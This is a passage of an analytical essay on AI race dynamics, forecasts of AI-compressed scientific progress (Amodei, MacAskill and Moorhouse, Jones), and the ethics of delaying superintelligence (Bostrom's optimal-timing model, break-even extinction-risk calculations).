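Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The committee that oversaw the project had already discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet in May 1943. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

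The project thus needed the fear of Germany to start, but not to continue. By the time the fear proved groundless, there were laboratories, factories, careers and two new enemies to justify going on. Unlike his colleagues, Rotblat had a reason for taking part that could stop applying, and he noticed when it did. OpenAI has a similar history on a smaller scale. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but the company didn't slow down when ChatGPT put it ahead in 2022, and China later replaced Google as the rival used to justify racing. Few people who now cite China have said what evidence about China would change their minds.

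The years after the war are relevant to the other assumptions. The Soviet Union sped up its own program after Hiroshima, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for it at Los Alamos, and tested a bomb in 1949. The Allied project had therefore helped create a rival where it had none, and spying shortened its lead. The US did not come to dominate the world in the four years when only it had the bomb. Aschenbrenner could answer that the US had few bombs at first and that superintelligence would be a far greater advantage.

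The comparison with Germany is flawed because fear of China in 2026 is more justified than fear of a German bomb still was in 1945. Germany had no serious bomb program, while Chinese companies have excellent models and may be only months behind. Germany's defeat also permanently ruled out a German bomb, but a Chinese government that isn't racing today could start next year.

The comparison makes racing look worse in two other ways. Rotblat wanted a bomb as a deterrent, which required only having one too. The case for a decisive advantage over China requires staying far ahead, which is harder and more threatening to the other side. Also, an atomic bomb did nothing until somebody dropped it, whereas a country that hurries to build superintelligence and then learns that its rival was not racing may be unable to keep the system inactive.

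## From near AGI to a century of science in a decade

Labs and governments racing to build AGI assume that it will quickly change a great deal. The best-known forecast of this change is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Forecasts like this are about AI's impact and don't depend on when it arrives.

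The near date for AGI matters once someone uses it to promise benefits by a particular date. In October 2024 Amodei thought that, if AI developed very quickly, the world might see the results 7 to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. His earliest date for powerful AI had slipped in the meantime, so his forecast now leaves a year or two less for the science.

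### How Amodei gets to ten times the speed

Amodei imagines a data center running millions of copies of an AI that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Many biologists doubt this would help them much, because AI can analyze data but can't produce more of it. Amodei replies that his AI would do the whole job of a professor who runs a laboratory. It would choose the experiments, invent new ways to measure things, and carry out the work by controlling robots or instructing people.

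His main argument starts from an estimate that about one discovery a year opens up a whole area of biology, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Small projects that nobody thought promising produced many of the discoveries, so money wasn't the main obstacle. Most also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

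This evidence is suggestive, but all of it comes from successes. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. A shortage of insight doesn't fully explain the CRISPR delay either. In 2005, biologists worked out what the sequences were for by matching them to viral genomes, which other people had to sequence first.

Amodei's full factor of ten also depends on his assumption that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries drive only half of all progress, AI makes them ten times as often, and the other half continues at its old pace, then biology advances 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress.

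He doesn't think that intelligence can do everything. An air force with too few planes, he points out, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and some experiments have to wait for the results of others
- missing data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them
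- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- people, including their laws, their habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these obstacles over time, though not around physical law. Until then, the obstacles also limit what recursive self-improvement can add, because an even smarter AI would have to wait for the same experiments. He is very skeptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Although the second forecast requires at least as high an average speed, he finds it more believable because an unavoidable delay can use up most of a single year but only a small part of ten.

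### A forecast based on research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure for all of technology, not just biology, by counting research effort instead of discoveries. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and they expect AI research effort to keep growing far faster than that after AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. Even in their conservative case, where developers can no longer scale up training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over a decade.

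More effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level that technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so ten times as many researchers get only 5.6 times as much done. The exponent −2.4 reflects that easy discoveries tend to come first, which makes each advance harder than the last. The US record fits this pattern. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth lagged.

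For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold. Because problems then get harder ten times as fast, effort must also grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. In this equation, a ten-million-fold increase produces over 300 years of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

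Their forecast could come true even if Amodei's fails. They average over all technology, so very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. Amodei's forecast is mainly about curing diseases, and they name drug development as one of the slower areas.

AI researchers as a group were less confident. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster two years after AI reached human level, and an 80% chance of the same after thirty years.

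### What a slow step does to the total

Both forecasts depend on how much the slow parts of research hold back the rest. The simplest way to calculate this comes from computer science. It is known as Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces it to 1967, when it described the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

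1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the time that AI can speed up | AI does it 10 times as fast | AI does it 100 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

To make research ten times as fast, an AI that works 100 times as fast as people must take over work that now fills about 91% of research time. If the AI works only ten times as fast as people, the low end of Amodei's range, taking over even 99% is not enough. And if scientists spend half their time waiting for cells to grow, an AI that can't shorten the wait can at most double the speed of research.

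*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a harsher example. If writing a design takes 20% of a project and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast. This holds only if AI helps with nothing else and the steps happen strictly one after another, which isn't how real projects work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a much more generous assumption, which explains much of the disagreement. Based on labor's share of research costs, they treat thinking as about 70% of research, and equipment and physical work as the other 30%. In their equation, more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. With ten million times as much thinking and no additional equipment, research would at first go almost 5,000 times as fast. If thinking is instead 70% of research time in the bottleneck formula, research can never go more than 3.3 times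 as fast. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. A brilliant scientist gets more out of a microscope than a mediocre scientist does, but a million brilliant scientists sharing one microscope wouldn't get a million times as much out of it.

In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an intermediate assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. They assume that extra researchers first take on the work they can do in parallel, so each one adds less than the last. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast. The calculation doesn't account for discoveries getting harder, and they admit that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

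### Ways around the slow steps

The formula treats f as fixed, but people who expect compressed progress think that AI would raise it.

AI could also run many experiments at the same time. A hundred three-year clinical trials run at once still take three years, but they may produce a hundred drugs instead of one. In 1988 John Gustafson made a similar point about computers, which people use to do more work in the same time as well as to finish the same work sooner. This works for independent problems, but a cure that needs four three-year studies, each designed from the results of the one before, takes twelve years however many researchers there are. Amodei assumes that testing each drug takes about a year and that only a few tries are needed, which fits easily into a decade, but three four-year tries wouldn't fit.

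Choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if experiments became the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing them and analyzing the results. How much time this would save depends on how often experiments now fail for reasons a better scientist could have foreseen, and nobody has a good estimate of that for biology.

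The largest gains would come from replacing slow steps. Cells in a dish or computer simulations might replace some animal tests, and robots might build and staff laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months, so investors would be eager to build more. But the accuracy of a simulation of the human body depends on the measurements used to build it, and scientists would first have to make many of those measurements the slow way.

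### Mathematics and theoretical physics

AI can speed up nearly all of a mathematician's work, because mathematicians don't have to grow cells or recruit patients, and computers can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Compressed progress should therefore appear in mathematics first, and it did in 2026.

In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". As one example, it cited an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In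 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

Checking long proofs used to be slow too, because experts could take years to read them. OpenAI had a Lean version of the local smoothing proof the day after its models found it. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. AI agents have also translated older proofs into Lean. In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days, supervised by one researcher. Agents at Axiom Math, a startup, spent 24 days translating the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, and found errors in the published arguments.

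Whether this amounts to decades of mathematics depends on what mathematics is for. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only ever its "residue". On that view, progress is now limited by how fast people can absorb the results, and a proof millions of lines long adds less than it seems to. But an engineer or cryptographer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it at once.

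Theoretical physics is a harder test because physicists also have to decide what to calculate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, though an expert in a neighboring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without internet access. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

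Yet AI agents working alone have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because calculation comes only after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned the question into something definite to work out. Their problems were already in that definite form, and most required applying a known method to a new case. In the researchers' experience, AI agents choose problems poorly and don't readily switch to an easier one when they get stuck, though they say they can't quantify this and it may not last. If calculation takes half of a theorist's time, an AI that does it instantly only doubles the theorist's output.

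AI's successes in mathematics fit this explanation because humans had already chosen the problems, 167 years earlier in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Medicine

One step in biology has already become vastly faster. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one year work that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken laboratories 80 years. They add that a drug designer can't learn everything about how a protein behaves from its predicted shape. The US drug regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2021, when DeepMind released the program, and 50 again in 2024. That isn't evidence that AlphaFold failed, because three years is too short for a protein's shape to lead to an approved drug, but it means patients may wait years to benefit from a faster first step.

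Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has taken longer to test in people than to discover. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months instead of the usual several years. The early human trials then took about three years. In results published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, 18 of them on the highest dose, and a regulator would normally want much larger trials before approving the drug.

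A new drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and clinical trials take up roughly half of that time. If AI did everything before the trials instantly and left the trials unchanged, each drug would take about half as long to develop.

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to tell whether it helps. He is right that stronger drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, and Amodei notes that they approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months.

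This is a good answer for diseases where researchers can soon tell whether a treatment works. So many people were catching COVID that the vaccine trials quickly had enough cases to compare. Governments also paid to manufacture doses in advance. Alzheimer's disease and aging develop over many years, so a researcher testing a drug to prevent them has to wait, however well the drug works. Amodei accepts that work on aging needs a quicker measure of success, such as a reliable sign in the blood. He also concedes that if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it by then.

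### The economy

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse take normal technological progress to raise productivity by about 1.25% a year. A century at that rate makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive, and fitting it into a decade would take growth of about 13% a year. Output per hour isn't quite the same measure, because it also rises when firms buy more equipment, but the gap between 2% and 13% is too large for that to matter.

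This is evidence against the view that the models of 2026 would transform the economy as soon as they could prove famous theorems. It doesn't refute either forecast, because both begin only once powerful AI exists. The bottleneck formula would have predicted a small effect. Workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time and AI halved that time, output per hour would rise by 2.9% in total, spread over the years people took to adopt the technology.

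Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that still hold everything else back. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix quickly, he writes, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so by this reasoning unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth eventually, but only after it has automated the vast majority of weak links. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) takes his argument to mean modest effects for a decade or two.

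*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, finds that machines improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Automating a task therefore raises growth, but the tasks that people still do then limit it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports the paper's results as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. A summary by Markus' Academy, a webinar series, puts the delay at 75 years.

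The results depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, and economic growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

Jones and Tonetti base their model on a past in which machines took over one task at a time and people kept the rest. AGI could also do the tasks people kept, such as deciding which matrix to invert. If it arrives, many weak links could disappear within a few years of each other, and the remaining ones will be physical and institutional. Someone who thinks AGI is close can therefore accept the theory of weak links but doubt the dates economists derive from it.

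### The case that change will take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that institutions will determine how quickly AI changes the economy. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates three processes that run at different speeds: researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organizations adopt the products. Large economic effects come only after all three, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

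They have since taken the possibility of a sudden break more seriously. In 2025 they rejected scenarios in which AI takes off quickly, and thought that superintelligence, as usually described, was incoherent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still thought that nothing a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception for a discontinuity became more important in November, when METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

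The same month, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new organization to study the bottlenecks. It counts predictions of a compressed century among views that often ignore organizations, regulation and society. This is unfair to Amodei, who discusses all of these obstacles at length. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) describes the disagreement more accurately. It agrees with much of his essay but predicts slower progress, because it treats human failings, institutions and laws as stronger constraints than he does.

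Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who point out that clinical trials are slow and leave it at that. They ask how to speed up drug testing, for instance what prevents more testing by computer and how regulators should change. In the formula, f depends partly on political choices, so two countries with the same AI could get new treatments at very different speeds.

### Which objections have survived

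Proving the Riemann hypothesis took both originality and a very long argument, so after 2026 it is hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people already know or that it gets lost in long arguments. AI-written proofs also haven't piled up waiting for human experts to check them, at least where the proofs are in Lean.

The objection that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers holds up better. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Those results date from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. The results are also compatible with METR's findings, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

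Amodei's forecast depends most on whether slow experiments will hold back AI-driven research, and this remains largely untested. A drug that AI designed in 2026 would normally still be in trials in 2030, so cures would be a late sign that he was right. An earlier sign would be a rise in the number of new tools for biology, which he thinks could go from about one a year to ten. If biologists are still getting one CRISPR-sized advance a year several years after powerful AI arrives, his main premise will have failed, however quickly regulators approve drugs.

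## From faster science to promised abundance and the cost of delay

Lab leaders promise much more than faster scientific discovery. They say AI will cure most diseases, make goods plentiful and free people from having to work. These promises make slowing down look harmful, because people would die waiting for a delayed cure, while hardly anyone suffers if a theorem arrives a year late.

### Who has promised what

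The table lists promises by five company leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta.

| Speaker and date | What he promised | What he says it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, much faster economic growth, abundance and a renaissance of democracy | Keeping control of AI, preventing misuse and handling economic disruption |
| Altman, June 2025 | Enormous gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity | Solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available |
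| Hassabis, spring and summer 2025 | Perhaps an end to disease within about a decade, and "radical abundance" | Everything going well, and a fair division of the gains |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | A personal superintelligence for everyone, along with abundance | Rigorous work on new safety risks, and wide access to AI |
| Musk, November 2025 | Work becomes optional in 10 to 20 years, and poverty ends | Mass production of humanoid robots |

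Amodei's 2024 essay was more specific about medicine. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes the essay's forecasts as preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thought people might live to 150. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes his reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". The comparison is weak because much of the earlier rise came from saving infants and children from infections, while reaching 150 would require slowing aging.

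Altman made his promise in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity and what the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the future "can be vastly better than the present". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the essay's central thesis to be that AI is all upside, which isn't quite fair because Altman put solving the alignment problem first.

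In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, defined abundance as "intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable, and more valuable" to its users. The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models by 80%. OpenAI can deliver this kind of abundance by selling better AI for less, whether or not anyone's rent or medical bills go down. Readers of these promises, however, probably imagine plenty of medicine, energy and housing.

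### What has to happen after a discovery

Hepatitis C shows that a cure can exist for years without reaching many of the people who need it. In December 2013 US regulators approved sofosbuvir, a pill that, combined with other drugs, cures more than nine patients in ten. Gilead, its maker, charged $84,000 for a twelve-week course, although researchers estimated that the pills cost less than $140 to make. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, negotiated a far lower price, made its own version, screened most of its adults and treated over four million people. It has nearly eliminated the disease. Worldwide, about 50 million people still had hepatitis C in 2022, and over 200,000 died of it that year.

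After a drug is discovered, somebody has to make it and pay for it, patients have to be able to get it, and governments have to decide that it matters. If AI is to make the discoveries, people first have to keep control of the AI.

Amodei has acknowledged all of these steps at various times. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 and listed what a national security adviser should fear. The geniuses might have hostile goals, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they participated peacefully in the economy, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. In the abstract of his 2024 essay, he also said he expects that distributing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort.

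The other leaders leave more of the steps unspecified. Hassabis forecasts how much there will be to share but calls its distribution a political question. Musk expects a "universal high income", which assumes that someone will collect money from the robots' owners and pay it out. Zuckerberg's plan covers access to AI, but a sick person with a brilliant AI assistant still needs a factory to make the drug. According to Fortune, Altman has called for political change on the scale of the New Deal. Fortune also reported in April 2026 that critics saw OpenAI's policy ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

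### How a promise becomes a reason to hurry

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Altman has used a gentler version of this argument to call for more data centers. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet* describes his September 2025 post *Abundant Intelligence*, in which he called for massive investment to make AI as universal as electricity. Altman suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough to find a cure for cancer, or to tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that nobody would want to choose between the two, and argued for building more computing power to avoid that choice.

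Amodei has personal reasons to feel the urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", but in the same essay he argues for slowing down. A person can therefore accept that people will die because of delay and still want some delay.

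Whether to wait depends on how many lives each choice would save. About 60 million of the world's 8.1 billion people die each year. Suppose that safe AI would prevent all of these deaths, and that developers can either finish it now or spend another year making it less likely to kill everyone. Waiting costs 60 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δ saves 8.1 billion × Δ lives on average. The two are equal when

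Δ = 60 million / 8.1 billion ≈ 0.74%

By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.74 percentage points. The table gives the break-even figure for other delays and for less effective AI.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One month's delay | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 points | 0.74 points | 1.5 points |
| Half | 0.03 points | 0.37 points | 0.74 points |
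| A tenth | 0.006 points | 0.07 points | 0.15 points |

These figures slightly overstate the case for hurrying, because hurrying saves nobody if the AI then kills everyone. If AI finished now carried a 20% risk of extinction, it would have only an 80% chance of saving the 60 million, and a year's delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to break even.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. To favor waiting, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would need to believe only that two years' work could lower it to 8.5%. In the 25% version of Gan's model, each month of extra haste added about 1.3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, roughly twenty times the monthly reduction needed to justify waiting. Gan assumes his risk levels, and he counts losing control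 of AI as a catastrophe even if not everyone dies. But his estimate could be several times too high and still favor waiting.

The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never live if humanity died out. It assumes that AI's cures would reach everyone, although tuberculosis still kills over a million people a year, decades after doctors learned to cure it. It also counts lives instead of years of life. If AI cured diseases without slowing aging, a typical person it saved might gain 15 years, while the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. A year's delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by only 0.28 percentage points.

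Delay can also create risks. In one case in Gan's model, slowing down backfires because safety researchers learn nothing from the extra time and dangerous models stay in use longer at each stage. A badly designed pause could also push the work into secret or military programs. Chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ends. An estimate of Δ has to subtract these dangers, and could be negative.

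Andreessen's conclusion follows if Δ is close to zero. He believes it is, having in June 2023 called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. People who disagree can reply that if blocking a life-saving AI is a form of murder, then so is rushing out an AI that kills people whom another year of testing would have saved.

Delays in medicine have prevented deaths as well as caused them. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide by asking for more safety data. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Andreessen's claim about "any" deceleration is also too broad. If labs trained new frontier models more slowly, biologists could still use AlphaFold and every other model they already have.

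### If future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to require extreme haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling them.

But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Ten million years is 1% of a billion-year future. Bostrom defined existential risk as the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He concluded that reducing this risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

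At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. When only people now alive count, the delay must cut the risk by 0.74 points, about seven million times as much. Whether future people count changes the answer far more than any dispute about drug trials or death rates.

Bostrom knew that not everyone would count future people this way. On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so nobody suffers a loss by never being born. He wrote that a utilitarian with this view should care more about speed, because only rapid progress could keep today's people alive long enough to enjoy the results. Such a utilitarian has to balance the risk of death from old age against the risk of death in a catastrophe.

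### If only people now alive count

Twenty-three years later Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease instead of Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

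(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure also compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while researchers make AI safer, Bostrom's model is much more cautious. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate afterward, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

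(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table shows how long people should wait, calculated from Bostrom's formula and his values for m₀ and m₁.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
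| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because a year or two is enough. Unless the risk is extreme, they are also short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would give people 40 more years on average. Only about 0.74% of people die each year, because most deaths come in old age, and this current rate is the right one for judging a delay of a few years. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 6%, rather than the 18.6% implied by Bostrom's death rate. Starting from a 20% risk, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly a decade.

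Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favors waiting, because the extra centuries of life then count for less. He says that expecting a better life after AGI favors launching sooner, as does giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose or less time to wait.

He also expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

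It is hard to see who would carry out the second half of this advice. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading lab gives up some of its lead, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. A lab that has hurried to AGI because delay means more deaths will have the same reason to skip the pause.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that nobody has asked the public for its consent. Just as surgeons need a patient's consent, he thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He doubts they would get it, because he thinks most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the advice by saying that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

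When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments. He said that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it deserves a voice among others. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. A critic replied that governments may favor the living and still be far from indifferent to extinction. Another commenter pointed out that the paper's calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. In a note at the head of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had planned a companion analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, but that it "might never get done".

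Consent also matters because people's interests differ. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher risk. An old man who runs an AI company could therefore be acting in his own interest by taking a risk that most younger people would refuse.

### Why longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

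Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making life better. He measures how good a year of life is for the person living it, which economists call its utility, with the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, with today's American average set to 1. The constant ū sets the value of being alive, with death at zero. The curvature γ sets how quickly extra dollars lose value as consumption rises. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and more wealth always makes life noticeably better. When γ is greater than 1, the utility of a year can never rise above ū, however rich people become.

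Jones chooses ū to match estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. If γ is 2, ū is 7. Life today then scores 7 − 1 = 6, and infinite wealth would raise the score to 7, an improvement of only a sixth.

In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At first the ratio is 10 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their utility, so the value of a year of life measured in consumption keeps rising, even if utility has a ceiling. Society should stop when that value reaches 10. If γ, which measures how quickly the utility of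 extra consumption falls, is 1, society stops after 40 years, 55 times richer, having taken a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, so society should never start.

Jones then treats the danger as a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

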